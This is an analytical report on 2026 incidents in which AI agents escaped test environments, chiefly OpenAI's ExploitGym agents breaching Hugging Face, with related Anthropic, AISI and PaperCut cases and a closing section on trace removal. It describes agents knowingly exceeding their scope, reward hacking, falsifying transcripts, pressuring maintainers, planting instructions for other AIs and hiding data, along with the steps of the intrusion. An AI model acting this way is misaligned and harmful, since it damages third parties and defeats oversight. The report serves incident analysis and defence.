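Agents had done this by 26 May. In late June, another group of agents used a separate, previously unknown flaw and a credential shared by many test machines to gain administrator control of the server. On 4 July, their traffic overwhelmed the server. OpenAI took it offline, withdrew the shared credential from new test runs, blocked the vulnerable functions and brought up a rebuilt version early on 6 July. Agents reached an outside website again shortly after midnight on 8 July.

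The repair closed the flaws that the agents had already used, but the server still connected the sandboxes to the internet, and the agents found more flaws in it. On 9 July OpenAI's outbound controls blocked a direct connection from one agent, which then went out through Artifactory instead. A rule limiting the addresses that Artifactory could contact would have blocked that route whichever flaw the agent had found. The list of allowed addresses would have had to be short, because an approved site that accepts uploads from strangers can still carry an attack. Later that week, agents uploaded a harmful package to a public store and had Artifactory fetch it.

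### Other people's machines and accounts

The agents reached Hugging Face from OpenAI's network through a machine that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. The customer had put an application on the internet that required no login and was used to run a different security benchmark, CyberGym. Agents first ran code there on the morning of 9 July, and by the evening they had full control inside the customer's container (an isolated package of software that shares a machine with others). Modal says its own platform and isolation held.

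OpenAI's chronology also mentions agents sharing an access key for CyberGym, so a login might not have kept them out for long if the key was also public. Restricting the container's outbound connections would have been a stronger safeguard than a login. The customer's application had to run code that other people submitted, but it is hard to see why that code needed access to Hugging Face.

The agents stored files on a second outside platform, which OpenAI refers to only as Organization 1. On the evening of 9 July, they found one of its users' credentials in a public archive of pasted text, and they uploaded their first files 45 minutes later. Until 13 July they used the account to hold stolen credentials, replies from Hugging Face's systems and material for further attacks. OpenAI found no sign of harm to the platform beyond the misuse of this one account. An expiry date on the credential,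 or a scan that found it before the agents did, would have kept them out of the account.

The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's July count, the agents used four accounts belonging to outsiders, on four services. One served as a relay and one as storage, and these probably belonged to the Modal customer and the Organization 1 user. The agents only read from the other two and did not use them to get into Hugging Face. They also used free public tools, such as sites for sharing text or taking screenshots of web pages, without taking over any accounts on them.

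These customers were connected to the attack only through a leaked key or an open application. But Hugging Face saw hostile traffic coming from a machine that one of them rented, so a customer who had no part in the attack can look like the attacker until someone works out who controlled the machine.

### From an uploaded file to production workers

On the morning of 10 July, an agent found 14 valid Hugging Face user tokens with upload permission in a public dataset hosted on Hugging Face. It posted them where the other agents could see them. The count of 14 comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues, who worked from the agents' transcripts, mention two working credentials at about the same hour. The difference matters little here, since one token would have been enough to gain access.

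A platform can search the data it publishes for its own tokens and cancel any it finds. That would have removed this link, but it is the control in the table least certain to have stopped the intrusion. Hugging Face accounts are free, and agents had been trying to open their own, though some ran into checks against bots. The tokens meant they didn't need their own accounts, but with a little more persistence they might have managed to open them.

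Agents then used the accounts for a more serious intrusion into Hugging Face's servers, which automatically open uploaded datasets so that visitors can browse the rows. Shortly after 04:30 on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that exploited a flaw in this process, and the worker that opened it returned its own settings, including credentials for production systems (those that run the live service). The agent could read files this way but could not yet run commands. Eleven and a half hours later, agents exploited a second flaw in the same dataset software to run code on 41 production workers.

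Agents had probed this part of the platform before. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, drawing on Reuters, reports that the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller traced unusually formatted files to two Hugging Face accounts that OpenAI's agents had taken over from 13 May. Two outside experts agreed that the activity matched that of OpenAI's agents. None of the researchers found evidence that these attempts led to a breach.

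Two controls could have interrupted the attack. First, the software could have refused files that contained instructions or referred to anything outside the upload. After the attack, Hugging Face closed the two paths the agents had used (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026), but a service that reads many complicated formats will probably have other flaws. The second control limits the damage from such flaws by running the workers in an isolated environment without credentials worth stealing. The first flaw would then have exposed very little, and the second would have given the agents a machine from which they could not reach other systems. Rapid7 also recommends this approach. Workers still need some access, so in practice their credentials should only allow them to fetch files and store results.

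### From one worker to several clusters

Hugging Face's workers run in clusters, groups of machines under shared software that decides which program runs where. A program in a cluster has its own account for making requests to that software. On the evening of 11 July, agents used the accounts they had reached through the workers to obtain more powerful ones. One route gave them full control of a physical or virtual machine that hosted several programs. Another gave them a stored secret for the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters, and they used the secret to list about 54 destinations.

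Around midnight, on a weekend, the agents gained administrator access to one cluster, which was read-only at first. Early on 12 July, agents also started their own program in another cluster, with access to the host machine. According to OpenAI, the agents went from first running code on a single worker to having administrative and host-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

Least privilege would have broken the chain at this point, and the incident offers some direct evidence of this. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol exploited the same flaw on a different worker and obtained temporary credentials for the machine. It could use them to look up that machine and the program on it, but the system denied its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. The other agents got further because they found accounts with broader permissions. Producing dataset previews surely doesn't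 require a worker account that leads, in a few steps, to the tool that controls access to every cluster.

### Into the internal network

The stored secrets included a key for Hugging Face's private network. Late on 12 July agents used it to enrol the Modal customer's machine, which the network then treated as one of Hugging Face's own. This let them bypass the network restrictions that protected the company's private code, and they downloaded four private repositories. They had also taken credentials for cloud services and the staff messaging platform, and had used Hugging Face's signing material to forge a token that gave them a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account.

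The stolen key alone would not have admitted the agents if the private network had required someone to approve each new machine. A key that worked only once, or expired after an hour, would have protected the network nearly as well. A system can keep its signing key in a separate service that signs on request and never releases the key, though an intruder who can send requests to that service may still misuse it.

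On 13 July agents altered a private code repository and proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code. Nobody merged the change, so it never reached the live service. Hugging Face says it found its public models, datasets and published packages untouched. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, whose names suggest a connection with the benchmark. The agents also read some records of search queries.

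Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, cautions that the absence of a tampered package does not show that the intruder was unable to tamper with one. The agents did have some ability to write to private code. It is hard to say how far they would have gone, because many of them stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, including some that had been coordinating the rest. Wijk and colleagues think that an outside process at OpenAI ended them. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. The modest harm to customers was therefore due partly to luck and partly to Hugging Face's response.

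### Old methods, only faster?

Some security professionals think the techniques are familiar. The SANS Internet Storm Center argued in July that only the operator's speed and autonomy were new. If that is right, organisations need to adopt the measures their security staff have long asked for, and sooner than planned.

Most of the chain supports this reading. Human intruders also commonly use leaked keys, applications without a login and accounts with excessive permissions. Hugging Face said the agents followed "a standard escalation shape" after gaining a foothold. Even when agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July, they relied partly on a Linux flaw that was already public and adapted an existing attack.

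Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that the release notes for the corrected version of Artifactory credit OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities. Some of these may have played no part in the escape, since OpenAI also searched for flaws afterwards. Attackers have long used flaws that nobody else knew about, but finding them took rare skill, so small organisations could reasonably assume that nobody would use one against them. That assumption weakens if an agent can find a new flaw during a test exercise.

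The Hacker News reports that, according to the same release notes, the flaws combine into a critical attack if the owner has enabled anonymous access, a setting that JFrog leaves off by default and advises against in production. A configuration mistake may therefore have contributed to the attack, along with the newly discovered flaws. Both OpenAI and Hugging Face also have a reason to stress the attack's sophistication, because it makes the gaps in their own defences look more forgivable.

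The number of attempts also matters. The 17,600 recovered actions average about one every 22 seconds over the four and a half days, although noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* describes most of the work as done in a single day. Even at their busiest, the agents were far slower than an ordinary scanning program, but they chose each action based on the last result instead of working through a fixed list. Most of the recovered actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). In Hugging Face's view, agents sharply increase the number of paths an attacker can test and the speed at which it replaces a failed one.

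If any one idea for getting in has a 1 per cent chance of working, an agent that tries a single idea will almost certainly fail. If 300 agents each try a different idea, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95 per cent, because the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^300, or roughly 5 per cent. This depends on the ideas being truly different. Trying the same thing 300 times against a secure defence works no better than trying it once, and at Perplexity tens of thousands of requests got the attacker nothing. Parallel attempts are most dangerous to organisations with many small weaknesses, which most organisations of any size have.

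The strongest evidence that the agents did more than work quickly is that they shared discoveries. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but they found a way to leave messages on the package server. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack (Wijk et al.). When one agent found the first flaw in Hugging Face's dataset software, another reproduced it and posted its work. Within hours, the share of active agents taking part rose from about a fifth to over 90 per cent. Agents took on separate tasks, and a few assigned tasks to others.

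Like criminal groups, these agents divided their labour and traded stolen keys. But criminal groups rarely bring several hundred skilled people up to date in a morning, and their members don't usually volunteer for experiments likely to ruin their own chances. Some of these agents did volunteer, when others persuaded them that the result would help the group. Later agents could also use what earlier ones had found. On 19 July, agents running a different model found signing keys that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package server, and used them to regain administrator access.

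The agents may have been less organised than this account suggests. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, and they warn that its summaries may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were. They also describe duplicated work and conflicts between agents. The evidence that sharing took place is stronger, since OpenAI's own records show credentials and working techniques passing from one test run to another.

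"Old methods, faster" therefore fairly describes most individual steps but is a poor guide to the path as a whole. A defender who accepts it may conclude that quicker patching is enough, but OpenAI's rebuilt package server shows how little time that can gain, and defenders can't patch a flaw they don't know about. Outbound controls and narrow permissions work without anyone knowing which flaw the intruder will use, so these old controls become more valuable when agents can find new flaws. OpenAI similarly concluded that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication matter as much as ever, but that no organisation should rely on any single one of them.

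Hugging Face is not a typical case. The agents there were given the task of breaking into software, had fewer safeguards than customers' agents, and in some cases had far more computing effort than OpenAI's products allow. By comparison, the agents that probed statistics sites in May and June were doing ordinary research tasks, and there is no proof that their probes succeeded.

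## Intrusions that people direct and intrusions that nobody asked for

Hugging Face could not tell from its own records that its intruder had come out of another company's test. It treated the agents as attackers, shutting them out and replacing stolen credentials. The connection emerged on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Knowing the source did little to reduce the clean-up, but it changed how another intrusion could be prevented. OpenAI could switch off the evaluation behind this one and had good reason to, whereas a criminal would probably have moved to another server.

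| Cause of the intrusion | Who wanted the access | Example | What would prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile operator | The operator | Attack on PaperCut customers | Fast patching, blocked accounts and servers, prosecution |
| Badly set-up test | Nobody | Anthropic's security tests | Checked isolation, a stated scope, someone watching the runs |
| Agent exceeding its scope to finish a task | Nobody, though the operator wanted the task done | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Solvable tasks, different training, limits that hold when an agent ignores instructions |

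One incident can have several causes. In OpenAI's test, the network and the tasks had faults, and the agents also broke their instructions. Even agents directed by a criminal can go beyond the limits that person set.

### Attackers who hand the work to agents

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, its coding agent, and traced it to a group it labelled GTG-1002. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the group to the Chinese state with high confidence. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few. Its operators told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security firm and split the work into tasks that each looked harmless.

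Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, such as looking for weaknesses, testing credentials and sorting stolen data. People intervened at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from scouting a target to attacking it. The percentage measures labour and is a poor guide to who was in control, because someone who picks the victims and approves each escalation is directing the intrusion even if software does most of the work.

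Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its results, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Security researchers doubted parts of the account at the time. Anthropic had published no technical indicators, such as network addresses or file signatures, that others could have used to look for the same intruder, and it did not show how it had arrived at the figure of 80 to 90 per cent. Dan Tentler, a security specialist quoted by Ars Technica, asked why attackers would get so much useful work out of models that frustrated everybody else. Anthropic also sells the product it was describing, so a report that the product is dangerously capable is partly an advertisement. These are good reasons to distrust the percentage, but they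 do not show that the campaign never happened.

Evidence for a campaign a year later is much stronger because two companies examined the attacker's own infrastructure. GreyNoise, which runs a network of sensors that attract attackers, tracked a probably Russian-speaking operator who broke into at least 440 installations of the print management program PaperCut. GreyNoise linked these to 395 named organisations in 48 countries and knows of other victims it could not identify.

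PaperCut published an advisory about the flaws on 27 August 2026. The operator set up a workspace on the afternoon of 31 August, and the agents compared the vulnerable and corrected versions of the software and practised on a purpose-built laboratory network. Just under four hours after starting, they were running commands on a victim's server in Australia. The main campaign began the next morning with hundreds of agents, which got into 11 organisations in the first 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. When the attack tool failed that afternoon, the software found and fixed the fault automatically.

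Most of these intrusions did not go very far, at least while GreyNoise was watching:

| What the attacker obtained | Installations | Share of the 440 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to run commands on the PaperCut server | 440 | 100% |
| Credentials | 280 | 64% |
| Secrets of the operating system or the wider network | 147 | 33% |
| Administrator control of the victim's network | 12 | 3% |

According to GreyNoise, the operator had not followed up on most victims, so the last row does not show a 97 per cent success rate for the defenders. The takeovers that did happen took between 5 and 144 minutes, including seven minutes for a high school in the United States. At one target, a web firewall run by the internet company Cloudflare stopped the attack. Nearly half of the compromised installations belonged to schools and other educational bodies, probably because PaperCut has many customers in education.

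The operator had a list of 28 countries to leave alone, starting with Russia and China. But by GreyNoise's figures, 20 of the 440 installations were in countries on that list, nine of them in South Africa, where the attacker also gained control of one network. GreyNoise does not know why. The agents may have disregarded the list, or they may have been given the wrong targets. The operator sorted targets by country with a free database of internet addresses, and a wrong entry would put a South African school on the target list.

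A person was still steering the campaign. At one point on the first afternoon, the software asked for permission to continue. The security company Blackpoint Cyber recovered the project's files and reports in *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* that they recorded interruptions by the user along with finished work and next steps. In another case the person did less. *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), from UT Austin RSOC, a security operations centre at the University of Texas, describes a session log in which an agent chose its own targets after a single human prompt. When the software it chose first turned out to be hard to exploit and not widely used, the agent compared ten other product families to find one with more installations, but ordinary good configuration stopped the attack.

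The remedies depend on where the model runs. Anthropic could ban the accounts of GTG-1002 because Claude runs on servers that Anthropic controls or can monitor. The PaperCut operator used Codex, OpenAI's program for running coding agents, with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so the safeguards in OpenAI's models could not block the attack. No developer can prevent such an intrusion by training its own model to behave better. For the victims, the best protection was to patch PaperCut in the five days between the advisory and the mass attack, or to keep the server off the open internet.

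### Tests that reached real companies

Anthropic did not intend for Claude to enter a real company's systems. Of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, six led to an intrusion. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions wrongly described the environment as a simulation without internet access. They also set no limits on where to look. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, which provided the test environment.

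In four of the six runs, the invented company in the exercise had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated target, found the real company and attacked it, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but this did not make it stop. In two of them, it then reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

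In another run, Mythos 5, a later model, published a malicious software package in a public registry, expecting the fictional company's machines to install it. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Claude used credentials from that machine to get further into the company's systems. The model had noted early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It later dismissed this concern because it didn't recognise the organisations that certify secure web connections, and it took the year 2026 on the machines' clocks as proof that the environment was staged.

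The model put considerable effort into opening the accounts it needed to publish the package, including several failed attempts to find money for a phone number. Anthropic thinks a human tester would probably have realised by then that this was no longer an exercise. The company says the model's conduct fell short whatever the model believed about its surroundings, and it plans more training on this point.

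In the sixth run, an internal research model failed to reach its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after working out that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the challenge and concluding that the target was real. Anthropic tried to notify the affected organisations and reached two, neither of which had detected anything.

The Gemini model that entered three companies during Google's test in May was also supposed to be offline. Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had entered another company's system during testing. Irregular was involved at all three developers, so one contractor's arrangements could affect several laboratories at once. But each developer could also have checked for itself whether its supposedly sealed environment had a way out. Anthropic admits that neither it nor Irregular did this properly,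 and that nobody watched the runs as they happened.

The easiest way to prevent intrusions like these is for a tester to try opening an outside website from inside the environment before letting the agent in. Anthropic also thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if its instructions had stated which systems were in scope. Neither measure would have stopped the PaperCut operator, who wanted the agents on the internet and had chosen the targets.

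### AISI's test with the internet open

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise that compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Seven models made 122 runs in total. AISI deliberately let the agents use the internet to download tools and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

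In 10 of the 122 runs, AISI found 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

The comparison is only approximate because the runs affected one another. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions during one long effort, and it left public notes offering to cooperate and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the notes and used them. The task prompt was also wrong in some runs, so the models may not all have faced the same difficulty.

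That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code, and it planted instructions where other AI systems might read and follow them. A member of the public who was suspicious of one piece of code opened it in an isolated environment, so it did no damage. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says several of these attempts failed only narrowly, because somebody was paying attention.

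AISI's security staff noticed unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. By then, the agent had been active for up to three days.

AISI offers several reasons why the agents went out of bounds. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt made it look impossible without going beyond the intended scope. The agents had internet access but no specific instruction against attacking or deceiving people there, because AISI had thought this unnecessary for models that developers had already trained to behave safely. AISI also cannot say when, if ever, the agent's reasoning distinguished the exercise from the real world. But it is hard to blame the test entirely, because in some runs the agent went out of bounds even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

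Some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' models, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, but there is little to support this in AISI's case. AISI sells no model, and it disclosed its own lapses in its report, including its failure to revisit a decision about internet access as the models improved. By AISI's account, GitHub, the code-hosting site where much of the agent's activity took place, confirmed that some of it broke the site's rules and helped to remove what the agent had left.

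### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents had been given a harder version of the same problem. In ExploitGym, an agent must use one named flaw in a program to retrieve a flag. Some of the tasks are probably impossible, as OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 (22 per cent). Yet 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board were among those 198.

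If impossible tasks had nothing to do with it, they should have made up about 22 per cent of the tasks discussed. Instead, an unsolved task was roughly 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

The association is very strong, although a target that nobody has solved is not necessarily impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate from the benchmark's creators that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be exploited through the named flaw, which is more than the 22 per cent that nobody has solved. One possible explanation is that models reached some correct answers by routes the creators did not intend.

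OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by a route its designers did not intend. In reinforcement learning, a training program scores the model's attempts and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely, including any cheating that goes undetected. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It used a fault in the set-up to reach the original, copied the answer and received a reward. Another agent had to give a post on a practice website a particular time stamp, but the page had no setting for the time. It took control of the underlying machine, changed the time there and was also rewarded.

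OpenAI reviewed the reasoning its models wrote during training and found that cheating and probing of the surrounding systems became more common as training went on. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had also been trained to persist and to work with other agents. In the ExploitGym runs, agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to probe their sandbox and join the message board. OpenAI had let some of them reason far more than its products allow.

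OpenAI's report describes the attack roughly as a search for the answers, which might be expected from an agent with an unsolvable task, a long time to work on it and a training history that favoured workarounds. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' transcripts and reached a slightly different conclusion. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without exploiting anything. They did not submit it because they had read the paper on ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained it.

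Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face at its busiest hour. Among their reasons, 97 mentioned wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and only 21 mentioned helping other agents or strengthening the group. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent, and solutions or records were the main motive for about 30 per cent. An AI model sorted these motives, and the investigators did not have time to check its work closely. The agents had also misjudged the scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI's set-up did not check the route to a flag at all, so the flags the agents already had would have passed.

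Most ExploitGym agents never got involved. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them from 7 July, and about 1,200, at most some 6 per cent, used the message board. Of the 533 agents that had already spent at least four hours on the board when the attack began, over 90 per cent soon joined. This suggests that most agents stayed out mainly because they had no occasion to join. Agents with solvable tasks had less reason to go looking.

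The agents' reasoning shows that they understood what the task allowed. Their instructions told them to use only the named flaw. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues often found such statements and found no agent that concluded the attack was part of the exercise. Many agents also tried to falsify the transcripts that they thought the scorer would read.

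A few agents held back. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset through an account it had accessed, and a fellow agent vetoed the idea as social engineering. None of the agents told a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six in which an agent considered doing so. Some of these agents reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it.

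Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worked in haste, but their findings have other limits. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading for them, was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it gave a misleading account. They had no access to the research model, so they could not rerun it with solvable tasks or different instructions. The link between impossible tasks and the attack is therefore a strong correlation with a plausible mechanism, but no experiment has tested it.

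### Did the environment fail, or the model?

Anthropic described its three intrusions as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, the training meant to make a model act as its developers and users intend. This argument is strongest for the beginning of each run, when Claude had been told to attack a target and that nothing it could reach was real. A human tester with the same briefing might also have attacked any system that responded. The harm followed from the false statement in the prompt, and a true one would probably have prevented it.

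The argument gets weaker as the runs go on. A human tester who discovered that the "simulated" company had live customer data would be expected to stop and call whoever set up the exercise. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 found this out and carried on. The research model did stop, so the environment cannot explain the whole difference. However, Anthropic rightly warns that three uncontrolled incidents are a poor basis for comparing models.

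Test environments also can't explain why agents probed statistics sites in May and June, because those agents had only research questions to answer. But as in the other incidents, they did so after the ordinary route had failed.

Events at OpenAI came close to testing both views. Agents were back on the internet about a day after OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations with a rebuilt package server, which suggests that the environment was not the whole problem. The fault also does not seem to have been limited to one badly trained model, because the agents that took over the server again on 19 July ran on a different one. A defender of the environment view can fairly reply that the repair left the sandboxes connected to a server with other flaws, but any environment large enough to be useful is likely to have some flaw nobody has found.

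The two explanations are also connected through training. If OpenAI's training tasks had all been solvable and properly sealed, agents would have earned no rewards for breaking out of them. A fault in a training environment becomes a habit that the model carries into environments without that fault. So when an agent reaches someone else's server, both the training environment and the model have arguably failed. The training should be corrected, but even so, the model should not be in use.

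Human oversight also failed. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that one of its agents was scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. Stopping the evaluation that day would have been quicker than improving the model's behaviour or tightening the network.

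Operators are safer if they build as though the model will fail. Working limits on what an agent can reach will contain both a badly behaved agent and a misinformed one, while an operator who blames the model and waits for better training has no protection in the meantime. Developers cannot rely on these limits alone, because their customers will run the same models in environments that nobody has checked.

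### How readily do models leave their scope?

The test incidents happened without the protections that paying customers usually get, so they may exaggerate the danger in ordinary use. After the attack, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises systems outside its scope while attempting ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, using the harness and standing instructions from its products could cut the rate of such compromises more than 100-fold, compared with the short, general instructions OpenAI uses for research models. The product instructions encourage an agent to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. OpenAI also found that a second model, which customers can use to review risky tool calls before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the attack transcripts it tested.

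This is encouraging and fits AISI's and Anthropic's suspicion that clear instructions would have helped. But the result is preliminary, and it comes from the company whose agents caused the incident, on a test it designed afterwards. OpenAI also claims only that the changes "can" cut the behaviour. The report attributes the reduction to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and to Codex in another. The harness and the instructions changed together, so the figure does not show how much the instructions alone helped. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, so it is unclear how often the behaviour still occurs.

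Instructions also have limits, since the Hugging Face agents broke the rule to use only the named flaw. A model may treat a warning about other people's systems differently from a rule about how to score points. Agents doing everyday tasks also go beyond what anyone asked. Claude, for example, visited the Georgia vote dashboard during an employee's ordinary work.

The size of an operation also matters. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a 100-fold reduction would have left about seven. With so few agents to share discoveries, the attack would surely have been slower and might never have got going. With hundreds of agents, though, even a very low rate still results in an intrusion.

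AISI has since tested this kind of behaviour in simulated supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and the targets were out of scope.

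The exercise was a simulation, and OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse were off, so neither figure is an estimate of how often customers' agents attack strangers. An agent might also behave differently if its reasoning suggested that the targets were fake, as Claude's reasoning did about targets that were real. The figures also count only completed attacks, which require both a willingness to leave the scope and the skill to succeed. Astra is the more skilled model, so it would have the higher score even if the two models attempted such attacks equally often. The distinction between willingness and skill hardly matters to a potential victim, who is harmed only by completed attacks. It matters a good deal to a developer, which can train a model to be less willing but would find few customers for a less skilled one.

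Anthropic took some comfort from its newest model being the one that stopped, but in AISI's tests of OpenAI's models, the newer one completed unrequested attacks more than four times as often as the older one. The findings cover different companies' models and come from very different tests, and the first rests on a single run, so they don't show a trend in either direction. An operator that replaces an agent's model with its successor can't assume that the limits that held the old model will hold the new one, and needs to test them again.

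## What counts as removing traces

Some of the records that AI agents left when they went outside their scope in 2026 are now missing. *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says*, an article by the news agency AFP in The Straits Times, reports that the security firm behind the findings could not determine whether the cover-up was deliberate. Most readers take "covered up" to imply a purpose, so the headline goes further than the firm's findings.

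Trace removal means deleting, altering or hiding records of an action, or arranging for them not to last. The definition leaves out purpose because investigators can often see that a record is missing long before anyone can explain why.

### Four ways to lose a record

The simplest way to remove traces is to delete them, either by erasing the relevant log entries or by wiping the whole log. The deletion can be detected only if something else shows that the entries existed, such as a break in the entry numbers or a second copy on another machine.

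An altered record stays in place but has false content. For example, the agent in AISI's test edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless. Alteration is harder to notice than deletion, because an investigator who finds a record that looks complete has little reason to look for another version.

A record can also survive where some investigators can read it and others cannot, such as behind a private account or inside an encrypted file. According to OpenAI, an agent encrypted a 16-megabyte archive of private benchmark data during the attack on Hugging Face, then stored it in a public dataset. The public could see the upload but not its contents. OpenAI, which ran the agent, was later able to describe the contents.

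An agent that uses a channel whose records expire leaves the same gap without deleting anything. A disposable mailbox may close after two days, and some messaging services discard each message within hours. OpenAI's agents also sent some requests through short-lived tunnels, which connect one machine to another. Because the service deletes the records on its own schedule, a defender watching for log deletion will see nothing unusual.

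Some records contain little information from the start. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police had blank name and contact fields, which made the sender hard to identify but did not remove any record.

### Ordinary reasons for a missing record

People who respond to an intrusion also destroy evidence. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff shut down six programs agents had started, disabled 311 repositories that had carried the agents' message board and removed 22 administrator accounts agents had created. They also reinstalled machines the agents had compromised. Someone who saw only the result might mistake it for an intruder's work.

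The difference is that the staff had authority over these systems and kept copies of important material. When they took the package server offline on 5 July, they preserved its storage. They also preserved the agents' files when removing them from Organization 1's platform, and those files connected OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face. Authority alone does not make a deletion innocent, since a company can clean up its own servers to hide its mistakes. A copy made before the clean-up that someone outside the team can access is better evidence of good faith.

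Some clean-up is so routine that few people would think to explain it. After agents proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code on 13 July, somebody closed the request and deleted the branch, the separate version of the code that held the change. Developers do this every day with rejected proposals, but an intruder who wanted to hide the proposal would leave the same result. Investigators could tell the two apart only with a record of who deleted the branch.

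Privacy settings are harder to judge because their purpose is to hide information. Urlquery's public reports include an image of the page the service opened, so a company checking a suspicious link that contains a customer's details has good reason to keep the report private. That usual reason does not apply to an agent looking up national health statistics, which has nothing confidential to protect, although the agent may have other reasons to use an account.

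Organisations also delete old logs on a schedule, to save storage or to comply with data protection rules. This differs from trace removal because someone set the rule before the event, and it would have deleted the record whatever it contained. But an expiring channel relies on the same kind of rule, which the service applies to every user. The only difference is why a particular user sent its messages that way, and the service's own logs will rarely record the reason.

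### MITRE's category for removing indicators

Security teams commonly describe intruders' behaviour using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. Its entry on removing traces, *Indicator Removal*, describes adversaries who selectively delete or modify traces of their activity, such as log entries and command histories, to blend in with legitimate use. According to the entry, this may delay recognition of an attack without preventing detection entirely.

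Indicator Removal now belongs to a tactic called Stealth. According to the April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 19 of the ATT&CK catalogue, released on 28 April, split the older tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth, which covers hiding among legitimate activity, and Defense Impairment, which covers damage to the controls that would catch an intruder. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28*, a vendor's guide to the change, notes that attackers' behaviour did not change with the release. The current version, 20, followed on 13 October. The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists no withdrawn techniques for ordinary business systems, so Indicator Removal remains in the catalogue.

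The split separated one familiar kind of trace removal, clearing the system logs on Linux and Mac computers, from the rest. MITRE now includes it under *Disable or Modify Tools* and treats it as an attack on the owner's defences. This makes some sense, because clearing a whole log, unlike removing a few telling entries, destroys the owner's record of everyone's activity and not just the intruder's.

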